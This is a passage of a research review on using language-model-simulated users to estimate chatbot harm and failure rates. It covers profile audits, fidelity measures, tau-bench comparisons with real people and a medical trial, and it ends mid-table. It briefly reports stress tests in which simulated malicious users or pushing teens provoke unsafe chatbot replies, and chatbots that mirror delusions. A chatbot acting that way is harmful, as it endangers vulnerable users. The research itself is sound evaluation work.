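- **Lenient grading.** A reviewer suspected that models go easy on their own answers. In a new test with four models as graders, each gave its own conversations lower scores than the other three did, by 0.9 points on average. The bias was largest for Grok 4, at 1.8 points, and smallest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 0.2.

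The senior author works for Microsoft AI, which paid for the doctors' grading. Microsoft's own chatbot, Copilot, was not among the nine.

### Malicious users and changing symptoms

Simulated users can also test for harms unrelated to mental health. Zhou and colleagues wrote or adapted 132 scenarios in areas such as healthcare, finance and education. Some users have harmful goals, such as obtaining a controlled drug without a valid prescription. Others mean well but give vague instructions that could lead the agent to do something dangerous. Five users with different personas went through each scenario with each of 12 models. GPT-4o played the users, simulated the agents' tools and graded the results.

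The researchers found safety risks in 62% of the simulations. Models were more likely to fail when they had tools and faced a malicious user, while well-meaning users often helped models avoid mistakes by supplying missing information. Multi-turn conversations revealed up to three times as many risks as single malicious prompts, which supports using simulated users to find failures.

The 62% is a stress-test result, however, because the researchers chose scenarios likely to cause trouble and decided how many would involve malicious users.

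*SimAI* addresses a different weakness, that a fixed persona stays the same however the conversation goes. It bases its simulated users on psychological network models, in which symptoms and other mental states influence one another, so a user's condition can change during a long conversation. The failures it found resembled those that psychologists had found by playing patients. The study leaves open whether they also occur with real users.

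### From profiles to a deployment rate

An audit like SIM-VAIL can provide conditional failure rates for the user profiles that researchers have chosen. An average score is not a rate, so the evaluator has to pick a threshold, such as 7, and calculate the share of conversations that reach it. A threshold of 6 or 8 would give a different rate.

Averaging the profiles does not produce a real-world harm rate either. In SIM-VAIL's overall averages, each of the 30 profiles has equal weight, so psychosis counts as much as depression, which is far more common. The University of Oxford warns in its announcement of the study that the results do not estimate how often concerning exchanges occur in ordinary use.

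Weilnhammer and colleagues call their findings a "risk floor" because 30 profiles can't reveal every way a chatbot might harm someone. The term is reasonable if it means that other kinds of failure probably exist. But the findings don't establish a minimum failure rate, because users instructed to provoke failures may provoke many that ordinary users never would.

To get a deployment rate per conversation, an evaluator would need three further numbers for each profile:

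$$\text{deployment rate} = \sum_i p_i \times \frac{n_i}{N} \times f_i$$

Here *p* is the share of users who fit profile *i*, and *n* is the number of conversations a week in which such a person brings up the problem. *N* is the average number of conversations a week per user, across all users. The conditional failure rate *f* must reflect how these people actually write, so it may differ from the rate in the audit. The sum must also include a term for everyone who fits none of the profiles, unless the evaluator wants to estimate harm only to people who fit one.

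The same audit result can be compatible with very different rates of harm. In an invented example, 2% of users have OCD, each of these users asks for reassurance in one conversation a week, and the average user has ten conversations a week. These requests then make up 0.2% of conversations. If the chatbot fails in 30% of them, as it did in an audit, this profile contributes 60 bad conversations per 100,000. If these users ask only once every four weeks, the figure is 15. If, in addition, the chatbot fails only 3% of the time when nobody is trying to make it fail, the figure is 1.5.

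Some of the necessary numbers exist, but mostly for broader groups than the profiles.

| Number needed | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How common the profile is among users | OpenAI's weekly shares for signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal planning, and attachment to ChatGPT | Shares for depression and OCD, and for what each group wants from the chatbot |
| How often these people bring up the problem | OpenAI's shares of messages for similar signs, and Anthropic's figure of 1 in 330 Claude conversations with severe vulnerability | A breakdown by condition and intent |
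| How they phrase it | Companies' private logs, and some conversations in WildChat | A public sample from people known to have each condition |
| How often the chatbot fails without deliberate pressure | SIM-VAIL's healthy users, who had the same intents | Vulnerable users with no instruction to provoke a failure |

General health surveys could give rough rates of depression and OCD, but chatbot users may differ from the general population. These surveys also don't measure how many people with a condition mention it to a chatbot. OpenAI's figures avoid this problem because they count only people whose messages show signs of trouble. A share of messages already reflects both how common a problem is and how often people bring it up.

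Roughly 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Even if ChatGPT gave a bad reply to every one of them, there would be only about 10 such replies per 100,000 messages, whatever percentage an audit reports.

However, combining numbers from different studies is risky. Dividing GPT-5.4's observed rate of mirroring or escalating delusional beliefs, 5.2 per 100,000 replies, by that 10 per 100,000 would suggest that ChatGPT fails about half of the people who write such messages. More likely, the two labels cover different messages, since someone can express a delusional belief without showing the signs OpenAI looked for. The figures also come from different months and different groups of users. A valid calculation would use the same definition for the share of traffic and the failure rate.

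The last row of the table would be the easiest to fill. Researchers could run each SIM-VAIL profile again with the same vulnerability and wish, but without the instruction to make the chatbot fail. The difference between the results would show how much of the measured risk comes from deliberate pressure. Filling the other gaps depends mainly on the companies. They could have a language model sort a random sample of their conversations into the 30 profiles, then publish each profile's share without releasing any messages.

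## Do simulated users behave like the people they stand for?

A simulated user can write a lifelike message and still represent the public poorly. Many real people ask a chatbot to shorten a cover letter, so a simulated user who asks this seems realistic. If the user then warmly thanks the chatbot for a terrible draft, the conversation as a whole seems unrealistic. And 1,000 simulated users who each hold a believable conversation are still an unrealistic population if they are all patient and articulate, because some real users are curt, confused or angry.

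A harm rate is an average over a population, so it matters most that the simulated population is realistic, but single messages are easier to check. For *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to delusions and distress, two of the researchers rated individual simulated messages without seeing the rest of the conversation. Raters can confirm this way that a message expresses the intended level of distress, but they can't tell whether a simulated user recovers implausibly fast.

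Some differences appear only when researchers compare many conversations. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) gave people and simulated users the same kinds of planning task, such as organising a trip or learning a skill. In most of the tasks, people tended to work step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start. Any one of those requests would seem normal, but too many simulated users make them.

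### Measuring the distance between two populations

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, developed a way to compare whole populations. They took 5,000 coding conversations and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and used a summary of what each user wanted. A simulated user then pursued the same goal with a chatbot. The comparison has three steps:

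1. A language model describes how the user behaved in each conversation, including how they made requests, gave background, reacted to the chatbot and expressed themselves.
2. As in Anthropic's Clio system, software turns the descriptions into lists of numbers (embeddings) and groups similar ones, here sorting real and simulated users together into 500 clusters.
3. The researchers calculate the share of real users and the share of simulated users in each cluster, and measure how far apart the two sets of shares are.

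For the last step they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives a different result in each direction. If *p* is the share of real users in a cluster and *q* the share of simulated users, then

$$\text{behaviour missed} = \sum p \ln\frac{p}{q} \qquad\qquad \text{behaviour invented} = \sum q \ln\frac{q}{p}$$

The left-hand sum is large when real users often do something that simulated users rarely do, and the right-hand sum is large when the reverse is true. Here is an invented example with three clusters.

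| Behaviour | Real users | Simulated users | Contribution to "missed" | Contribution to "invented" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt orders | 30% | 5% | 0.54 | −0.09 |
| Ordinary requests | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Effusive thanks | 10% | 35% | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.41 | 0.35 |

Curt orders account for the first total, and effusive thanks account for the second. The researchers also report the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which captures both kinds of error by comparing each set of shares with the average of the two. It is zero if the sets are identical and grows the more they differ.

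They tested 24 simulators. For comparison, they also paired each real conversation with one in which a different real user had a similar goal. The table gives some of the Jensen–Shannon divergences.

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| HumanLM (a version trained on opinions) | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
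| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

On coding, even the best simulator was about nine times as far from real users as two groups of real users were from each other. On writing, the best simulator, UserLM-8b, was about 20 times as far, and it had an advantage because its developers trained it on WildChat. Larger models were not reliably better. Llama's 8-billion-parameter model, for instance, came closer to real users than its 70-billion-parameter one.

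The clusters also show which behaviours a simulator gets wrong. On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for alternatives and rejected proposed solutions about as often as real users did. But it failed to reproduce their terse, businesslike messages, and it added enthusiasm, gratitude, greetings and farewells.

The method seems to measure something real. Mehri and colleagues showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another. The participants picked the odd one out 87% of the time, against 33% for guessing. The ranking of simulators also changed little with a different clustering method or number of clusters.

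Still, the simulators may not account for the whole gap. WildChat's users mostly talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while the simulated users talked to a much newer model, Qwen3.5. Real people might also complain less and finish sooner with a better chatbot. Having real users talk to Qwen3.5 would show how much the choice of model matters, although a better chatbot is unlikely to explain all the greetings and farewells.

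### Combining simulators

Using several models to play the users often adds little variety to the simulated population, because many models play users in much the same way. Mehri and colleagues compared every pair of their 24 simulators on both tasks, and in 30% of the comparisons the divergence was below 0.10, far less than any simulator's divergence from real users.

Mixing simulators helps when they make different mistakes. If one produces too many curt users and another too few, a population drawn half from each will be closer to the real one. The researchers tested this by randomly choosing which of two simulators would play the user in each conversation. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 together had a divergence of 0.226, compared with 0.246 for Gemini alone. On writing, Gemini and UserLM-8b together had a divergence of 0.401, slightly better than the 0.411 for UserLM-8b alone.

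The Jensen–Shannon divergence is convex, so apart from sampling noise, a half-and-half mixture should never do worse than the average of its two members. The test is therefore whether it beats the better one. The mixture of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's gemma-4-31B-it did not do so on either task, and two of the four mixtures with UserLM-8b did worse on writing than UserLM-8b alone. Even the best mixture on coding was eight times as far from real users as real users were from one another, so mixing is an easy improvement but does not make simulated users behave like real ones.

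### Wordy, cheerful and forthcoming

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares populations on eight dimensions that are easier to interpret than 500 clusters. Its framework, realsim, covers what users are trying to do at each turn, the feedback they give, their emotions, what they reveal about themselves, what they know, how much they write, their style and their errors. The paper applies realsim to seven simulators and about 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, in 16 areas ranging from job applications to mental health.

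Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-4o-mini wrote 418 when told simply to act as a human user, and GPT-5.2 wrote 659. Simulated users also gave much more positive feedback, expressed joy more often, and volunteered more about their relationships, past and plans. UserLM-8b matched people better on most dimensions, but it wrote only 90 words. It also did not reproduce how behaviour varies by subject, such as real users expressing more sadness when writing songs and poems than when looking for music.

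Giving the simulator a detailed persona made one of these problems worse. When GPT-5.2 played a person suited to the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes, its output rose to 2,102 words per conversation. On realsim's measure of what users reveal about themselves, where zero is a perfect match, its distance from real users grew from 58 to 92. The other two models that the researchers tested with and without a persona showed the same pattern. This fits Naous and colleagues' finding that simulators repeat the details they are given.

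This matters for harm tests because most of them use detailed personas. A simulated user whose persona includes an eating disorder will probably mention it when asking for a diet plan, but a real person may not. Mentioning it makes the chatbot's task easier. Liu and colleagues conclude that tests with simulated users may make chatbots look better than they are. Their study did not measure the chatbots' failure rates, so it shows why these tests could overrate chatbots but not by how much.

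### Reacting to a bad chatbot

A simulated population could match real users of today's chatbot and still be useless for testing the next one. If the new chatbot is worse, real users will become annoyed, argue or leave, and the simulated users should too. To test this, Google researchers built a dataset of conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with a chatbot's help (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026, *ConvApparel*). Without telling participants, the researchers sent about a fifth of the tasks to a deliberately bad version, which misread keywords, wandered off the subject and searched the catalogue poorly. After each task, participants rated how they had felt at every turn. They reported more than twice as much frustration with the bad chatbot as with the good one.

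The researchers built three simulators from Google's Gemini models. The first received only written instructions, including one to quit if it felt too annoyed. The second also received the three most similar real conversations as examples at every turn. They made the third by training the model further on the real conversations.

In the most important test, the second and third simulators learned only from conversations with the good chatbot and then talked to the bad one. Both adapted roughly as people had, expressing more frustration, asking more clarifying questions and accepting fewer recommendations. The simulator with only instructions did not adapt this way. Meshi and Goldman (2026) wrote in a blog post about the *ConvApparel* study that it stayed "unnaturally polite and patient".

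The result is encouraging for simulators built from real conversations, but it covers one task and one kind of bad chatbot. Some people had also been frustrated with the good chatbot, so the training data already included messages from annoyed shoppers. Conversations with a chatbot that flatters users or agrees with their delusions might be much less like anything in the training data.

All three simulators produced conversations that could be told apart from real ones. The researchers trained a classifier that did this with 99% accuracy, and a simple program that used only words and pairs of words was 92% accurate. A language model without this training was right 57% of the time, little better than guessing, so evaluators shouldn't rely on asking a language model whether a conversation seems real.

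A language model and human raters both estimated from the transcripts how satisfied each shopper had been. Their estimates correlated fairly well with each other (0.58) but only weakly with the shoppers' own ratings (about 0.16). Similarly, when a clinician and an automatic grader agree about a transcript, as in SIM-VAIL, their agreement may reflect how the exchange looks from outside and be weak evidence of how it would affect the user.

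*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) measured how often users pushed back in WildChat conversations after the chatbot challenged or endorsed something they believed. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. GPT-6 Luna, playing the same users, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

Luna's pushback depended mainly on whether the chatbot was right. In one conversation, the user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed. The real user went on defending the idea, but Luna, simulating that user, explained why the idea was wrong. If simulated users did this in a test of whether chatbots reinforce delusions, they would talk themselves out of the delusion as soon as the chatbot endorsed it, and the test would underestimate the harm.

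The finding does not apply to all simulators. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 changed their responses between challenges and endorsements about as much as real users did, though they pushed back far more often overall. Even for Luna, the result depends on what counts as pushback. Luna often responded to a challenge by restating its request with phrases like "I meant". If all such replies count as pushback, its reactions no longer differ clearly from those of real users. Language models also assigned all the labels, and one alternative judge found almost no gap.

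### Can the fidelity measures be trusted?

A simulator that scores well on fidelity might still have serious faults that the measure can't detect. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) at UCLA and Arena, a company that compares AI models, tested the measures by damaging simulated users on purpose. They started with real sessions in which people worked with AI agents to make things such as web apps and games. A language model received a profile of each person and repeated the session with a new agent. The researchers then ran each session again with one defect added to the simulated user, testing ten defects in all.

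| What the defect distorts | Defects |
|---|---|
| Comparisons between agents | Favouring one agent; staying critical even when the agent does well |
| Behaviour across the population | Approving broken work; stopping too early; stating every requirement at the start |
| Faithfulness to one person | Pursuing a different goal; dropping requirements; changing writing style; switching language; diagnosing the agent's bugs |

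A good fidelity measure should give a damaged simulated user a lower score than an undamaged one. Zhou and colleagues counted a defect as caught if at least one measure in a suite reliably did so. By this lenient standard, two earlier suites, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together, caught six of the ten defects, and a third, VISTA, caught five. All three missed the favouritism, and their combined scores were higher for simulated users who approved broken work than for undamaged ones.

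The researchers' own suite caught all ten defects. It checks whether simulated users rank agents as real users do, whether they behave like real users as a population, and whether each one keeps the original person's goal, requirements and manner. The same team chose the defects and designed the suite to fill gaps the team had found, which limits how impressive the perfect score is. Other researchers could run a fairer test with defects the designers had not seen.

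Detecting a defect on average is also much easier than identifying which conversations are faulty. When the simulated user had the wrong goal, the new suite's best measure ranked the undamaged version higher in 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. If an evaluator used the suite to filter out conversations with the third kind of defect in the table, a threshold that let only 5% of those conversations through would also reject about 90% of the undamaged ones.

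The population measures also failed to detect the approval of broken work when half of the simulated users did it, though they detected it when all of them did. Making simulated users stop too early improved some of the scores. The undamaged simulators wrote more messages than real people, so cutting them off brought the average closer to the real one.

### How a realistic population can hide the wrong users

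Zhou and colleagues describe a simulated user that drifted from the original goal although no defect had been deliberately introduced. The real person wanted to start a YouTube channel and chose alternate history as its subject. The simulated user chose internet mysteries, named the channel "Ghosts in the Network" and had the agent design a logo to match. Both users rejected an idea, chose another, picked a name and asked for artwork, so comparing their behaviour would show little difference. The simulated user received full marks on both VISTA's measure of goal consistency and SWE-Together's measure of intent.

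MIMESIS-9B, one of the six simulators in the study, shows the same contrast. Its developers trained it to play users, and it scored 82 out of 100 for resembling the population, close to the best score of 87. It scored only 61 for faithfulness to individual people, while the other five simulators all scored at least 74.

Simulated users can pursue the wrong goals without distorting the estimated harm rate. If one drifts from history to mysteries and another drifts the opposite way, the overall mix stays the same. But the estimate will be too low if users drift away from the requests on which the chatbot tends to fail. This is a real possibility when assistant models play the users, since developers train them to avoid harmful subjects.

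For the invented chatbot, high-risk requests made up 0.1% of traffic and caused 10 of its 34 failures per 100,000 turns. If every simulated high-risk user drifted to an everyday request, the estimated rate would fall from 34 to 24, an error of nearly a third. But the shares of traffic would move by only 0.1 percentage points, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the true mix would be about 0.0003, far below the 0.02 to 0.03 that Mehri and colleagues found between two groups of real users. An evaluator could not see the error in this overall score and would need to check the rare, risky users separately.

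### Distressed, young and malicious users

The comparisons so far mostly involve people who are writing, coding, planning, shopping or building something. There are fewer tests of whether simulated users resemble people at higher risk, and those tests are weaker, mainly because researchers lack real conversations to compare with the simulated ones.

The most rigorous evidence on simulated distress comes from questionnaires. *The Average Patient* (2026) had 17 models answer standard psychiatric questionnaires as patients with a given condition and severity, then compared their answers with those of real respondents who had the same total score. The real respondents varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as the simulated patients, depending on the model and the questionnaire. On a depression questionnaire, nearly every simulated patient with a high score reported all of the first eight symptoms, while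 only about half of the real respondents with high scores did.

People are better than models at this kind of acting. In a study of post-traumatic symptoms, students who had been told to fake an injury for money answered "not at all" about 0.9 times as often as injured students with the same scores. For the models, the figure was at most 0.37. When the researchers gave a model a real person's symptoms to put into words, the simulated patients' interviews regained half to two thirds of the missing variation. The same approach might improve SIM-VAIL's profiles, which a reviewer criticised as textbook cases.

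Simulated patients also recover too quickly. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated people with depression to human ones over 16 turns of a counselling conversation. At every turn, more than 40% of the humans were still stuck on their problem, while most of the simulated patients began to move on by about the third turn. In a harm test, such patients would give a chatbot fewer chances to make things worse. SIM-VAIL's simulated users have the opposite bias, because they are instructed to keep pressing. The human conversations in *PSI-Bench* are an imperfect standard, since they came from crowd workers and people acting as patients.

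In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians typically rated the communication style of simulated users at risk of suicide as "somewhat realistic", or 3 out of 5. They identified a user's intended risk level 72% of the time and were usually only one level off when they missed it. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes the safety test that used these simulated users, warns against reading much into the realism ratings. Clinicians mostly know how patients talk in therapy, and people tend to be more direct with a chatbot.

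There is even less evidence for young users. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated 13- to 17-year-olds in more than 32,000 conversations with 18 chatbots. Four clinicians rated ten conversations to choose the simulator, and the one chosen was rated "very realistic" seven times out of 12 and "mostly realistic" the other five. No teenagers checked the messages. When the simulated teenager pushed back against a refusal or a safety limit, failure rates on mental health diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points. The failure rate for real teenagers therefore depends partly on how often they push back, and the study has no data on that.

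*Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (Murali, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated users aged 6 to 17 with records of real children's speech and found no significant difference in sentence length, variety of vocabulary or grammatical complexity. This is weak evidence of realism, because simulated children could match real ones on these measures and still ask a chatbot entirely different things. The researchers claim only that their simulated children are plausible, and point out that no large collection of conversations between children and AI exists.

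None of these studies tests whether simulated malicious users resemble real ones. Realsim leaves out most malicious users because it draws on the part of WildChat without toxic conversations. Malicious users may be especially hard to simulate, since an assistant model can refuse to play the part. A model refused once even in the study of suicide risk, where the simulated user had no harmful aim. But malicious users are probably the easiest of the three groups to study, because the full WildChat collection contains many real attempts to obtain forbidden content. Researchers could apply the clustering method of Mehri and colleagues to those conversations to find out which real tactics simulated attackers miss and which tactics they make up.

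## Do simulated users produce the same failure rates as real people?

Simulated users can write convincingly and still produce the wrong failure rate, while even large differences from real people's writing don't matter if they don't affect how the chatbot performs. Researchers have therefore compared failure rates directly, by giving people and simulated users the same tasks with the same chatbot. They have done this for customer service, medical advice, maths tutoring and writing.

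### Customers in four countries

Much of the evidence comes from τ-bench (tau-bench), a set of 165 customer-service tasks from 2024. In each task, an AI agent for a shop or an airline can look up and change records but must follow the company's policies. The customer has written instructions, for example to exchange a 500 ml water bottle for a 1,000 ml one and to accept a different material if necessary. The agent succeeds only if the company's database ends up in the one correct state and the agent has told the customer everything required. A language model normally plays the customer, but a person can take its place with everything else unchanged.

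Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first tested whether it matters which model plays the customer. The agent, GPT-4o, completed 67.0% of the 115 retail tasks when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was, which are failure rates of 33% and 24%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have seen the tasks in training, which could explain some of the difference. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for people and agents working together, reports a wider range. GPT-4.1 passed between 26.7% and 40.0% of 60 tasks, depending on which of four models played the user.

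Seshadri and colleagues then recruited roughly 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the retail tasks. To choose the tasks, they had GPT-4o play the customer five times in each. They picked three tasks that the agent never completed, three that it completed once, and so on up to three that it completed every time. This gave six levels of difficulty, and they compared people with simulated users at each level:

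$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}} \right|$$

Here *s* is the agent's success rate at difficulty level *i*, and *w* is the share of the human conversations at that level. The result is in percentage points, and zero would mean that the agent had the same success rate with simulated users as with real people at every level.

With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time and the calibration error was 15.1. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on the tasks it had never completed with a simulated customer, and with only 39.0% on those it had completed three times out of five.

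The simulated success rate over all 18 tasks was 50.0% because of how the researchers chose the tasks. The table compares this rate with the rate for each group of people.

| Participants | Success with people | Simulated rate minus human rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | −0.6 points | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | +10.6 points | 20.3 |
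| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | +3.8 points | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | +6.5 points | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | +6.3 points | 17.6 |

For speakers of Standard American English, the simulation got the average almost exactly right. It was still off by 11.7 points at a typical level of difficulty, but the errors went in both directions and cancelled out. With a different mix of easy and hard tasks, they might not have.

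For speakers of African American Vernacular English, the simulation overestimated success even on average. The gap in success between them and speakers of Standard American English remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI, while the differences between countries were not statistically significant. All the Standard American English speakers were White and all the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

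Some of the calibration error probably comes from the way the researchers sorted the tasks. With only five runs per task, the agent could fail every run of a task with a true success rate of 15%. If the true rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, even perfect simulated users would have a calibration error of about 9. Chance would then account for about 14 of the 31 points on the hardest tasks, but only about 3 of the 21 points on the tasks with three successes. Chance would not explain the difference between the American groups, since the researchers compared both with the same simulated results.

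The failures also had different causes. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers, but for only 24.5% of those with people. People more often caused the failure themselves, for instance by misunderstanding the task or doing only part of it. A developer could therefore get the right failure rate from a simulation and still be misled about what to fix.

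Small changes to the simulated customer's instructions had mixed effects. Telling it to be less polite reduced the calibration error for African American Vernacular English speakers by 4.9 points but increased it for Standard American English speakers by 2.4 points. Giving it an Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the equivalent change for Kenya increased the error by 8.6 points.

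### Thirty-one simulators and the User-Sim Index

A larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, 2026), compared 31 simulators with 451 people in the United States who played the customers. It used all 165 tasks and a newer agent, GPT-5.2.

They summarised the comparison in a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index, which is the average of six parts:

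$$\text{index} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100\,(1 - \text{calibration error}) + E}{6}$$

The four *D* scores measure how closely simulated customers match people in writing style, the information they give, how they ask for clarification and how they react to problems. The calibration error is similar to the one in *Lost in Simulation*, but is given as a fraction instead of in percentage points. *E* measures whether simulated customers rate the agent as people do in a survey after the conversation.

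Each *D* score averages several simple measures. Each measure compares how often people and simulated customers do something, and its score is 200 times the smaller rate divided by the sum of the two rates. For example, people used a polite word such as "please" in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o did so in 49.0%, which gives GPT-4o a score of about 48 out of 100 for politeness.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. UserLM-8b, which was trained on real users' messages from WildChat, scored 62.0.

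The index makes the best simulators look worse at predicting failures than they are, because four of its six parts measure behaviour. GPT-4o scored 31.5 for writing style, while groups of people compared with each other scored 87.4. But its calibration error was 9.6 points, not much worse than the 8.1 points between groups of people. An evaluator who only needs a failure rate can use the calibration error instead of the index.

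Even so, most of the general-purpose simulators understated the agent's failure rate. The agent failed with 36.4% of people but with as few as 22.2% of simulated customers. Zhou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon attribute this to simulated customers being too cooperative. Simulated customers supply details early, stay polite when things go wrong and readily try another approach.

One task involved returning an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the person gave just a name and postcode, then gave more information only when asked, and took eight turns. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, explained everything in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a related problem in which simulated customers break their instructions by taking shortcuts that still lead the agent to the correct result. The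 benchmark then records a success, although the agent never had to do the difficult part.

Over-cooperation is a plausible explanation for the inflated success rates, but the Carnegie Mellon team's attempt to correct it did not improve calibration. They told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people, but the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. Simulators trained specifically to imitate people instead produced success rates below the human one. The researchers attributed this to poor role-playing, since UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

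### More lifelike, less accurate

In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) examined this conflict between realistic behaviour and realistic results more systematically. They took 483 human conversations with GPT-5.2 from the Carnegie Mellon study, in which the agent had succeeded 61% of the time, and tested several ways of simulating the customers. The simulated success rate differed from the real one by 5 to 54 percentage points, depending on the method and the underlying model.

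Making the simulated customers more lifelike sometimes made the success rate less accurate. When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite played the customers, a judge found them much harder to distinguish from people with a method called PPol than with no persona. But the error in the success rate was 34 points with PPol, compared with 21 without a persona. A persona can change how difficult a task is for the agent, for instance by making the customer more stubborn than most people.

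The study's own method, CUE, turns a real conversation into a set of numbers and then into written instructions for a simulator. It reduced the error to 12 points with Gemini, but with Llama 3.1 8B the error was over 30 points, higher than with no persona.

Even when the overall failure rate was fairly accurate, the simulations were poor at predicting which conversations would fail. Kantharuban and Mueller gave simulated customers the same tasks as particular people and checked whether the results matched. The best score was 0.62, where 1 is perfect and guessing gets about 0.5. This is a bigger problem for finding out which users a chatbot fails than for estimating an overall failure rate.

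### The Oxford medical trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied a task where mistakes could be dangerous. Their randomised trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, involved 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read about a patient, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and had to decide what care the patient needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They also had to name the medical conditions behind their decision. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

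Given the full description and asked directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group. People using the models chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group, while the models alone did so in 56.3%.

Information was lost at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, largely because people left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Second, many participants did not include the correct suggestion in their answer. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions, only about a third of which were correct, and people were not very good at choosing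 among them.

The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient, telling it that it had no medical knowledge and should use short, everyday language. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right care in 57.3%. Both results were well above those of real people, though the rate for naming conditions was far below the 94.9% that the models achieved alone. The simulation therefore revealed some of the problem, but much less than testing with people did. One likely reason is that GPT-4o still recognised correct diagnoses despite its instructions.

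The simulated patients also varied too little. The simulation ran each of the 30 combinations of scenario and model ten times, and in 26 of them the simulated patient chose the right care either every time or never. Running more copies of the same patient would make the estimated failure rate look more precise without making it more representative of the public.

Simulated scores were also poor predictors of which scenarios people would find difficult. For choosing care, a scenario that scored 10 points higher with simulated patients scored only 2 to 3 points higher with people. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. These estimates are very uncertain because there were only ten scenarios for each model. The simulated scores also ranged from 0% to 100%, which makes a small increase among people more likely even if the simulation ranked the scenarios roughly correctly.

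### Tutoring and writing

The most favourable results come from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), in which 107 people held 909 conversations with nine chatbots, either to solve a maths problem or to write something such as an email, story or blog post. The participants rated each chatbot from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users, and a language model rated the chatbots in the simulated conversations.

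The researchers grouped the conversations by chatbot and by the difficulty of the problem or the type of document, which gave 27 average ratings for each task. Ratings from simulated users given the task but no personal profile correlated with the human ratings at 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. Adding a profile of the real person raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. For tutoring, the best profile covered only how the person interacted, such as how long their messages were and how often they asked for clarification. For writing, the best profile also included the person's preferences and background knowledge. A simulated conversation cost less than 3% as much as one with a person.

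Surprisingly, profiles helped here, although a persona made the results worse on τ-bench. Unlike the persona, each profile came from a real person's conversation about the same problem or document. The profile is therefore accurate, but may also reveal how well the chatbot did. For example, a student who kept asking for clarification may have had a confusing tutor, and the simulated student would then have instructions to keep asking. Taking each profile from a conversation with a different chatbot would be a fairer test.

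The correlation for writing is also weaker evidence than it appears. People gave similar ratings to all the chatbots except two small models, Phi-3 small and Phi-3 medium. If those two were always at the bottom, a simulation that put them there and ranked the rest at random would still have a correlation of about 0.52. The simulation with a profile clearly exceeded that, but the one without a profile barely did.

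Correlations also don't show whether the ratings are too high or too low overall. When Kantharuban and Mueller tested other simulators on the writing task, the scores for the finished documents differed from those in the matching human conversations by 2.2 to 6.1 points out of 10. When two people wrote about the same topic, their documents' scores differed by 0.9 to 1.5 points.

### Which way the errors go

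The table converts the success rates into failure rates.

| Comparison | Failure rate with people | Failure rate with simulated users | Factor error | Simulation makes the chatbot look |
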